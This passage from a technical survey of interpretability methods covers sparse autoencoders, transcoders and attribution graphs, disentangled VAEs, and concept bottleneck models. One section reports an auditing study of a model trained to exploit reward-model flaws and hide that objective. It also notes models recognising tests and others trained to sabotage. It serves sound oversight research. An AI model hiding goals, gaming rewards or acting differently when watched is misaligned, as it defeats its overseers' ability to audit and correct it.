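Absorption is more troublesome. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and "the word *short*" as two directions at right angles, and both are present at strength 1 when it reads *short*. Using two separate entries would add a penalty of 2λ. A single entry pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the activation just as well at strength 1.41, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an entry for *short* that also encodes its first letter, while the general "begins with S" entry stays at zero. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found this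 pattern in real SAEs. The general entry looks reliable on most words but fails on a few for no visible reason. An entry for deception could likewise stay at zero on a kind of deception that has its own entry.

Different training runs also produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 entries on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. About 30% of the entries were shared between runs. Each dictionary may list a different part of a much larger set of real features, but even then, an auditor who relied on a single dictionary would miss whatever appeared only in the others.

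Researchers don't know the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested feature recovery on artificial activations. They generated 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them for each sample. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size and average number of active entries. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200, although its reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance.

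A second version of the test imitated the large differences in how often features occur in real text. All four SAE designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three designs between 7% and 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This is worrying for alignment because the behaviour that auditors most want to find may be rare. The artificial features occurred independently of each other, which Korznikov and colleagues think made the test easier than the real problem.

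### Describing the entries

To label an entry, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what the texts have in common. To test this description, Korznikov and colleagues gave it to a second copy of the language model along with 100 passages, half of which activated the entry, and asked which ones did. The entry's interpretability score is the share of correct answers.

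These scores can be high even when there is little to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, and the entries scored about as well as those from trained models. A random network still passes on information about its input words, and an SAE can sort that information into interpretable entries. A convincing label may therefore describe a pattern in the text that the model never learned to use.

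Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder's weights. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. They trained these versions on Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 73,728 entries.

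The soft-frozen version came close to an ordinary SAE on every measure. Its interpretability score was 0.88, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE, and its explained variance, measured on another SAE design, was 0.79 against 0.85. It also did as well on an editing test, averaging 0.73 against 0.72. In this test, researchers swap an entry's values so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

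A direction that can move up to 37 degrees is not fully random, however. Up to 36% of its squared length can be learned, and the encoder is trained without constraint. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some measures. Their explained variance fell to about 0.6, their editing scores were between 0.57 and 0.63, and only about 30% of the entries with frozen encoders had interpretability scores above 0.7. Training the dictionary evidently has some effect, but the usual scores don't show whether it has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation, not a rejection of SAEs.

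### Explaining the computation

Madsen and colleagues object that a dictionary entry may help reconstruct an activation without being a causal unit in the model's computation. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example in which even the natural test for this, editing the entry and seeing whether the output changes, is misleading.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the model's output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces the activation (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The whole difference comes from the third neuron. The first neuron also differs between the inputs, but it doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is zero for both inputs.

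Suppose an SAE has an entry pointing equally along the first and second neurons. A researcher copies A's value along this direction into B, which changes B's activations from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) and raises the output to 1, the same as for A. The edit has this effect because it takes a signal that doesn't affect the model's output and writes it into a neuron that the model wasn't using. The experiment correctly shows what the edit does, but concluding that the entry carries the answer would misdescribe how the unedited model tells A from B.

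To explain a computation, researchers have to follow it from one layer to the next. SAEs make this difficult because an entry usually combines many neurons, each with its own non-linear function. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gets around this problem with a related tool, the transcoder. An SAE only reconstructs the activations at one point, whereas a transcoder learns to predict the output of a block of neurons from its input, using a wider layer in which few entries are active.

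Each transcoder entry has one direction that it reads and another that it writes. If an earlier entry is active at strength z, writes along d and feeds a later entry that reads along e, its direct contribution to the later entry is

z × (d·e)

The strength z changes with the input, but d·e is fixed by the weights, so researchers can inspect the connection once for all inputs. For example, an earlier entry at strength 2 with d·e = 0.6 contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

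Anthropic built on this in 2025 with attribution graphs, which map how a model arrives at a particular output. In *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, its researchers trained transcoders with 30 million entries in total on Claude 3.5 Haiku. To draw a graph, they run a prompt through the model and replace its neuron blocks with the transcoders. They freeze the attention pattern, which determines how information moves between words, and calculate how much each active entry contributes to later entries and to the output. They then remove the weakest connections and group entries with similar meanings.

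The transcoders don't reproduce the original blocks exactly, so the researchers add an error term at each layer and word, equal to what the transcoder missed. With these terms, the graph adds up to the model's actual output. But an error term has no label and nothing leading into it, so where one contributes a lot, the graph leaves that contribution unexplained. The graphs also don't show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

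One of the clearest graphs is for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Entries for Dallas activate entries for Texas, which, together with entries for capitals, lead to "Austin". The researchers tested this account on the original model by replacing the Texas entries with ones for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento", as expected from the graph. But Anthropic reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the published cases come from those successes.

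### Competing with simpler tools

If SAE entries matched the concepts a model uses, they should make good inputs for probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They trained probes on up to 128 SAE entries from Gemma-2-9B and compared the results with those of five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations. They expected the SAE to help most in difficult conditions, so they also tested with very few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data.

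Adding SAE probes did not help on average in any of these settings. To avoid choosing methods in hindsight, they used validation data to select the best method for each task, then tested whether including SAE probes among the options improved the final result. With plenty of data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. SAE probes outperformed the ordinary methods on 2.2% of the datasets.

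Some of the failures on unfamiliar data were easy to explain. One entry detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. On a French translation of the text, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate only for English.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used the highest value of each entry across all the words in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach, and the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose to 19.6%. When they also let the ordinary probes combine information across words, using attention, the share dropped to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

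Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on new datasets that included unseen jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat a harmful prompt in capital letters. A linear probe on the raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.999. No single SAE entry could separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training data. A combination of about 20 entries could, but it generalised less well than the linear probe to the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

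Some of the missing information was lost in the SAE's reconstructions. A linear probe trained on them had an AUROC only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on the new data. In response, Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They were less sure what the failure meant. "Harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not have an entry for it. They also came to doubt their assumption that a probe using a few clean concepts should generalise better than one using the whole activation.

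*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) also compares methods, in this case for steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in each of 32 languages, whatever language the question was in. The simplest method takes the model's average activation on text in the target language, subtracts the average for the source language, and adds the resulting direction to the model's activations as it writes. The SAE version calculates the same difference using the average values of the dictionary entries. The score combines how often the model used the right language with how relevant its answers were.

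| Method | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 84.5 |
| Changing language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Asking for the language in English | 67.7 |
| Direction found by a linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference between average SAE entries | 42.3 |

Information lost in reconstruction can't fully explain the gap, because Lamsiyah and colleagues added the SAE's reconstruction error back after each edit. But dictionaries were available for only five of the model's 32 layers, and the two methods worked best at different layers. The researchers therefore treat the result as a comparison of two complete procedures, which does not isolate the dictionary's quality. The linear probe scored nearly as low as the SAE, so a direction that detects a language well may still be poor at producing it.

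Some evidence supports steering with SAEs. After the *AxBench* benchmark found that simple baselines outperform SAEs, another paper replied that SAEs can outperform the baselines, as *Methodological disaster zone* recounts. Gains from SAEs can depend heavily on the prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment in which strengthening a group of sentiment entries in Gemma-2-2B raised the model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 45 to 82 with one prompt, but only from 86 to 89 with a better one.

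### Finding what nobody thought to look for

The main reply to these results is that probing and steering are the wrong tests for SAEs. The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts that SAEs may do worse on these tasks, where researchers know the concept in advance and can supply labelled examples, but argues that they are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts. For instance, an auditor might use one to find an unexpected bias in a model's answers, or a medical researcher might use one to identify a property of patients' notes that predicts their health.

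SAEs have already helped with a modest version of this. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best entries for separating their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. They corrected the data before training, which also improved the linear probes that later beat the SAE. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data.

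Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. One dictionary entry repeatedly responded to sentences that a standard grammar dataset had labelled as correct, but many of those sentences were ungrammatical. Three language models, voting together, disagreed with about a quarter of the dataset's labels. However, an ordinary probe could identify the same errors. In another dataset, of human and AI writing, an entry for full stops revealed that the AI texts usually ended with one. The researchers showed that an ordinary probe, run over a large collection of text, also reacted mostly to punctuation. These probes still needed the dataset's labels, so the comparison doesn't cover searches that start without labels.

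The best-known test of SAEs as an auditing tool is a 2025 experiment at Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the flaws, and it exploited the other five as well. They also trained it to conceal this objective when questioned.

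Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. Three had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not find it. The fastest team used an SAE, and one successful technique was to look for features that were highly active on the incriminating documents.

Marks and colleagues say that a simpler tool, which searches the training data for passages with similar meanings, could have led that team to the same answer. They found other uses of SAEs that outperformed this kind of search, including one that examined how the model represents the assistant character it plays. The game also gave an artificial advantage to the teams with data access, because a small part of the training data stated the flaws outright. A real model might pick up an objective from many scattered influences,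 with no single document that reveals it. Only four teams took part, and they differed in size and experience, so the result isn't enough to rank the methods. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a similar model so that others can compare auditing techniques (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

Anthropic has also used SAE dictionaries on models before release. Its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a search for entries that became more active over training when the model faced tests of misaligned behaviour. Some of these entries concerned fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model was increasingly recognising the tests as artificial. When the researchers suppressed such entries, misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests, which is some evidence that this recognition affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic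 ran another blind audit in 2026, on three models that it had trained to sabotage its work but had not trained to hide their attempts.

agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, calls SAEs the best attempt so far at decomposing a language model's concepts, while admitting that they had been no help in the author's own research. Lamsiyah and colleagues give more specific advice. They recommend a well-tuned probe for detecting a known concept, and a comparison with plain activation directions before anyone pays for a dictionary to steer with. An SAE becomes more attractive when researchers want to explore, or to reuse one set of entries across many questions.

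Researchers exploring a dictionary may find a suspicious feature, which they can then investigate by other means. Failing to find one proves much less, because dictionaries miss some features, especially rare ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that training an SAE on specially chosen text improves its coverage of rare concepts. But choosing that text requires at least a rough idea of what the model might be hiding.

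## Disentangled autoencoders and why data alone does not fix the coordinates

Researchers use dictionary learning to look for meaningful directions in a model that has already been trained. In the 2010s, image researchers tried to train networks to have such directions from the start, without labels. They wanted each number in one layer to represent a single property of the image, such as an object's size or colour. They called these properties "factors" and called a representation that separates them "disentangled". This imposes a light structure on the model, because researchers require the numbers to be separate but let the data determine what each one means.

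### The variational autoencoder and β-VAE

The usual tool is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). An encoder turns an image x into a short list of numbers, the latents, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. For each latent the encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw:

zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ

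Here εᵢ is noise drawn from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise limits how much information each latent can carry about the image.

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, trained the network to maximise

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards good reconstruction. It is the log of the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, averaged over the random draws. The second term compares q(z|x), the distribution of latents that the encoder produces for this image, with a fixed reference distribution p(z), called the prior, in which every latent is an independent standard Gaussian. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For each latent it equals

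½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

This penalty is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, so a latent that takes these values for every image incurs no penalty and carries no information. For a latent with μ = 2, the penalty is 2.3 if σ is 0.5 and 3.8 if σ is 0.1. The penalty therefore rises with precision, and β sets its weight. With β = 1 the method is an ordinary VAE, and β-VAE normally uses a higher value.

Higgins and colleagues reasoned that if the factors behind the images are independent, and the model is penalized for the information its latents carry, the most efficient code should give each factor its own latent. They tested this on 737,280 small images of hearts, ovals and squares in every combination of a set of positions, scales and rotations. To measure disentanglement, they took pairs of images that matched in one factor and varied randomly in the others, averaged the differences between the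 pairs' latents, and trained a linear classifier to predict which factor matched. The classifier was right 99.23% of the time with β = 4 and 61.58% with an ordinary VAE. However, the reconstructions were blurrier, and a high β could also make the model lose factors that affect only a few pixels. Higgins and colleagues noted that the latents were not guaranteed to match factors people find intuitive, although they found such matches very common.

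### Rotating two factors by 45 degrees

A two-dimensional example shows why there is no guarantee. Suppose that each image shows an object with a size s and a colour c, and that both are independent standard Gaussians. Now describe the same objects with two other numbers:

u = (s − c)/√2 and v = (s + c)/√2

This is a rotation by 45 degrees, so u² + v² equals s² + c². The probability density of a pair (s, c) depends only on that sum, so u and v are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that receives u and v can recover the size as (u + v)/√2 and the colour as (v − u)/√2, so both descriptions produce the same images with the same probabilities.

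The new description is entangled, though. An object with size 1 and colour 0 has u = 0.71 and v = 0.71. If its size grows to 2, both numbers rise to 1.41. Changing its colour also changes both numbers. Someone who saw only the images could not tell which description had generated them, however many images they saw.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that the problem is not special to Gaussians. Their theorem covers any vector z of two or more independent factors with a joint density p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). For any such z, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, while almost everywhere

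∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j

In words, changing any one of the original factors changes all of the new ones. The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate or reflect the resulting vector, using a matrix that has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

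All the mixing happens in the third step, which leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, as in the example. Infinitely many matrices can do this, so there are infinitely many functions f. Any decoder that generates images from z has a counterpart that generates the same images from f(z). A method that uses only the images can't distinguish between the two decoders, so its latents must be entangled with respect to at least one of z and f(z).

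Statisticians call the missing property identifiability, meaning that the data and the assumptions single out one internal description. They have long known that assumptions can restore it. If size and colour are spread evenly over a square, a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond, so anyone who assumes that the factors mix linearly can detect the rotation. A result from 1994 guarantees identifiability for linear mixtures of independent non-Gaussian factors. It does not cover the function f, which is non-linear and can bend the diamond back into a square. Locatello and colleagues point out that related results for non-linear mixtures date from 1999, and that their own theorem concerns arbitrary ways of generating data. Real images may have structure that a method can exploit, but the method then depends on an assumption about the images as well as one about the model.

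### Why β-VAE often worked anyway

β-VAE did rely on such an assumption, although its designers had not chosen it for that purpose. The prior looks the same from every angle, so the general objective does not favour any rotation. But the standard encoder adds independent noise to each latent, with its own σ, and this breaks the tie. If the decoder needs to know an object's size precisely and its colour only roughly, the encoder can supply a little noise for one and a lot for the other only when they have separate latents.

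The effect is easy to calculate for a linear decoder and small amounts of noise. Suppose that each unit of noise variance in size adds a to the reconstruction error, and each unit in colour adds b. Compared with the best code that keeps the factors separate, the best code at 45 degrees has a loss that is higher by

β log((a + b)/(2√(ab)))

With a = 9 and b = 1, the difference is 0.51β, so training favours separate latents. With a = b, the difference is zero, and no angle is better than any other. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) tested this second case with two factors of equal scale, and four restarts of a linear β-VAE produced arbitrarily rotated latents. Much like principal component analysis (PCA), the method was finding sources of variance rather than statistically independent factors.

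In the usual test images, the factors differ in how much they matter for reconstruction. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, gave a simplified model the true factors of the shape images and gradually increased how much information it could pass on. At first the model encoded only position, because drawing an object a few pixels out of place causes a large reconstruction error. It then encoded scale, followed by shape and rotation.

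Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested how much the method depended on this by making small changes to every image in two standard datasets. The changes were designed to alter the directions of greatest local variation without changing the underlying factors. The disentanglement scores of the leading VAE methods dropped drastically. A non-VAE method that used information about how the factors change over time did as well as before.

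### More than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also tested the methods in practice. They trained β-VAE and five other VAE variants on seven image datasets, including simple shapes, rendered cars and photographs of toys. They trained each method on each dataset with six regularisation strengths (for β-VAE, values of β) and 50 random seeds for each strength. All the methods used the same network architecture, with ten latents. They scored every model with six measures of disentanglement.

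The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a bad setting often beat one with a good setting because it had a better seed.

Researchers can't reliably recognise the lucky runs without labels. All six measures of disentanglement need the true factors or a large number of labels, and quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably predict disentanglement. Copying good settings from a labelled dataset was little help either. Settings chosen on one dataset did at least as well as randomly chosen ones 80.7% of the time when the dataset and measure stayed the same and only the seed changed. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure changed too.

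Stronger regularisation generally made the noisy latents less correlated with each other, as the methods' losses required. But with most of the methods it made the means μ more correlated, and in practice people use the means as the representation.

Finally, Locatello and colleagues tested whether disentanglement makes later learning easier. They trained classifiers to predict the factors from the latents, and divided accuracy with 100 labelled examples by accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. This evidence is limited because few of the models were well disentangled, and the study did not test whether people found the representations easier to interpret. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, covers more than 14,000 models and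 eight datasets. It also reports that the measures differ systematically in what they count as disentangled.

### Breaking the tie with a little supervision

A small amount of extra information can rule out the rotated description. Suppose two images show objects that are known to be the same size. If both objects have size 1 and their colours are 0 and 1, their original coordinates are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which differ in only one number. Their rotated coordinates are (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41), which differ in both. A method that requires one latent to stay the same across such pairs will reject the rotation.

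Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out when weak supervision is enough to disentangle factors. They studied labels for only some factors, pairs of images that match in a given factor, and pairs ranked by which image has more of it. A few labels can also fix the position of a chosen concept in advance.

Nobody needs to identify the factor that two images share. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello, Poole and colleagues considered pairs such as two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm, where some joints have moved and others have not. They proved that knowing how many factors changed is enough. The proof assumes unlimited data, continuous factors, and images that depend on the factors in a smooth and reversible way. The changes must also vary enough that, for each factor, there are two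 pairs in which it is the only factor that stays fixed in both. Every model that meets these constraints and matches the distribution of pairs is disentangled, although the order and scale of its latents remain arbitrary.

In practice the number of changed factors is unknown, so the researchers estimated it. For each pair, they measured how far apart the encoder's two distributions were for each latent, and set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest differences. They treated latents below the threshold as shared and replaced each one's two distributions with an average. Otherwise they trained the models as ordinary β-VAEs. Across more than 15,000 models and five datasets, including one of images of a real robot, they reliably learned disentangled representations without needing factor labels to choose between models. Unlike in the earlier study, the representations were also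 useful in tests of fairness, abstract reasoning and generalisation to shifted data.

Zietlow and colleagues mention two other remedies. One is an auxiliary variable, such as each image's timestamp, provided the factors are independent once that variable is known. The other is sparsity over time, the assumption that only a few factors change much from one frame to the next. Under the 45-degree rotation, a change in one factor alters two latents, so a preference for sparse changes selects the original axes. In all these cases the method uses the information to separate the factors, but a person still has to inspect the result to learn that, say, the fourth latent is colour.

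### Language models and linear maps

Recent theory gives a more encouraging picture for language models, at least at their final layer. A language model computes an activation vector f(x) from the text so far, and holds a fixed vector g(y) for every possible next token y. The probability of y is proportional to

exp(f(x)·g(y))

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem about two models that give exactly the same probabilities for every token after every text. Under the theorem, the models' final activations on a text x, f(x) and f′(x), are related by f(x) = A f′(x), where A is an invertible matrix. The theorem requires that neither the activations nor the token vectors lie in a smaller subspace. This is easy to satisfy in a model such as GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

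This rules out the bending in Locatello and colleagues' proof. If a linear probe can read a concept from one of these models, then a linear probe with adjusted weights can read it equally well from the other. But the theorem does not fix the axes, because rotating f(x) and every g(y) together by 45 degrees leaves every product f(x)·g(y), and so every prediction, unchanged. The theorem also applies only to the last activations before the output, whereas researchers usually place probes and sparse autoencoders in the middle of the network.

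Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, tried to connect these activations to concepts. They assume that a set of discrete concepts c, such as topic or sentiment, generates both the text so far and the next token. For a model that predicts perfectly, they show that

f(x) ≈ A[log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

The vector in brackets lists the log probability of every possible combination of concepts, given the text. This would explain why linear probes and steering directions work as well as they do. The result requires that the text and its next token together almost determine the concepts, and that the next token alone provides little information about them. Liu and colleagues report supporting experiments on simulated data and on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models.

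The matrix A guarantees less than it may appear to. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, while a model's activations have only thousands of dimensions, so A has to compress the list of combinations and may lose some concepts or make them overlap. The derivation also assumes that interpretable concepts generated the text. It shows that next-token prediction could capture such concepts if they exist, but not that a language model's features are the ones people would name.

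### Equally accurate models with different internals

Real models never agree exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues show that near agreement guarantees much less. They construct pairs of models whose predictions are arbitrarily close, measured by KL divergence, but whose activations are far from any linear map of each other. They do this by rearranging the classes. In one image classifier the vector for "cat" might lie next to the one for "dog", and in another next to the one for "lorry". If both models are almost certain that a picture shows a cat, this difference shows up only in the tiny probabilities they give to the wrong answers. As the models become more certain, these probabilities shrink towards zero, but the arrangement of the vectors in each model stays the same.

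Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in ordinary training. Some classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, performed about equally well but had substantially different representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the problem may shrink with scale. It may also be milder in language models, because the construction relies on near-certain predictions and language models often spread probability over several possible next words.

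Madsen and colleagues argue from this multiplicity for imposing structure. They point out that two models with the same accuracy can give contradictory explanations for the same input, and that the contradiction carries over to any steering or editing based on those explanations. They propose fixing the list of named concepts, and how they contribute to the output, before training. Separate training runs will still produce different weights, but people can read and edit every model through the same set of variables.

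This is a practical advantage, since an auditor would not have to start again with each new model. But post-hoc explanations aren't arbitrary just because they differ between models. If one classifier recognises cats by their ears and another by their fur, two different explanations can both be correct. An explanation that changes while the model stays the same is a more serious problem, as with the sparse autoencoders that gave different dictionaries from different seeds. Madsen and colleagues discuss both problems, but only the second casts doubt on the explanation of a particular model.

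### Does the theorem favour imposed structure?

*A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* cites Locatello and colleagues' theorem as evidence that structure "has to be intentionally built in". The theorem supports the weaker conclusion that recovering the factors requires assumptions beyond the data. Researchers can build those assumptions into the model, but they can also collect data in informative pairs or use a post-hoc tool with its own assumptions, such as a sparse autoencoder.

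Researchers studying a trained network also have more information than the theorem's hypothetical observer, who sees only images. They can read the weights, change an activation and measure the effect on the output. This can reveal a rotation that is undetectable from the data alone. For example, a ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate them 45 degrees counterclockwise, apply the ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1), so the rotated network computes something different. The theorem therefore does not show that trained language models lack recoverable structure.

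It also does not show that human concepts are the correct ones. Size and colour are mixtures of u and v, and the reverse is equally true. Labels for colour select the description that people prefer, which may be what an auditor needs, but they are not evidence that this description is the most natural one for the network. *A Taxonomy* concedes that a representation can be perfectly disentangled in the mathematical sense and still mean nothing to people.

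Supporters of post-hoc methods can also claim too much if they take the success of linear probes as evidence that ordinary training finds the right coordinates without help. β-VAE seemed to find them too, but it failed when Zietlow and colleagues slightly altered the images. A post-hoc method that works on today's models may depend on a similar coincidence, and researchers can only find out by testing it where the coincidence is absent.

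Adding structure before training has its own risk, which is that the model may not use the structure as intended. *The optimizer won’t just guess your intended semantics* illustrates this with a thought experiment. Programmers want a model of the world that they can read, so they fix its dynamics to a chemistry simulator they wrote and search only for a starting state and a rule for reading off predictions. They expect to find simulated diamonds where there are real ones, but the search finds a starting state containing a computer that runs a different, more efficient model of the world inside the simulator. The essay contrasts this with convolutional networks, which reliably treat an object the same way wherever it appears in an image because they cannot express any other solution. Few constraints are that tight, so a variable named "sports" can also encode information about gender.

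## Concept bottleneck models and the problem of leaked information

A concept bottleneck model uses labels to fix what its concepts mean before training, whereas a disentangled autoencoder lets the data determine what each latent means. The model predicts a list of concepts that people have named, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Early models of this kind fell out of favor because ordinary neural networks were more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea by showing that the loss of accuracy could be small, and that a person could improve the model's answers by correcting its concept predictions.

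### Two steps and three ways to train them

The model consists of two functions, one after the other:

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

The function g predicts a value for each concept from an input x, such as an X-ray, and the function f predicts the answer from those values. Researchers convert an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a loss that trains each neuron to match its concept's label. They need these labels only during training.

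There are now two losses. The concept loss L_C compares the predicted concepts with the true ones, and the task loss L_Y compares the predicted answer with the true one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concepts. The function f never sees a predicted concept until the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to g's predictions.
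- Joint training fits both functions at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C, where λ sets the weight on getting the concepts right.

Only joint training lets the task loss reshape the concepts. With λ at zero, the result is an ordinary network.

### Knee X-rays and bird species

Koh and colleagues tested the models on two datasets, one of 36,369 knee X-rays and the other of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. For the X-rays, the models used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. The bird dataset had 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as "black wings". The knee column below gives the root mean square error, roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true grades.

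| Model | Error in knee grade | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network using about a quarter of the training data. On the bird task, the bottleneck reduced accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points. Another network predicted the attributes only as a side task and did not have to use them to identify the species. It misclassified 16.2% of birds, so the concept labels were helpful, and forcing everything through them caused the loss in accuracy.

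The bottleneck models also predicted the concepts more accurately than linear probes on the ordinary bird network, getting about 3% of attributes wrong compared with 9.3% for the probes. When Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto backgrounds that no longer matched those in training, the ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, compared with 48–50% for the bottleneck models.

The main attraction was that people could correct the model's concepts at test time. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a blemish for a bone spur can change the bone spur value, and f then recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections helped on birds too, though a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. Independently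 trained models gained the most because their f had learned from true concepts. The bird results are optimistic, since Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes and assumed that the person correcting the attributes made no mistakes.

For one knee model, however, replacing the concepts with their true values slightly increased the error. This was a joint model with λ set to only 0.01.

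### How a score for black wings can identify the species

For example, suppose that half the photographs in a dataset show crows and half show ravens, and that "black wings" is the only concept. All the birds have black wings, so the true concept can't distinguish the species, and a model that used only this fact would be right half the time.

But g produces a score between 0 and 1, and joint training can push that score to 0.62 for crows and 0.68 for ravens. The function f then computes

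200 × (score − 0.65)

which is −6 for a crow and +6 for a raven. After the logistic function, the probability of "raven" is 0.2% for crows and 99.8% for ravens. Both scores are above 0.5, so the model also gets "black wings" right every time. Anyone inspecting it would see perfect concepts and perfect answers, although the answers depend on a difference that has nothing to do with wing colour. This is concept leakage.

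Suppose a user sees a score of 0.62, confirms that the wings are black, and sets the score to 1. The output of f rises to 70, and the model calls the crow a raven. If the user does this for every bird, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

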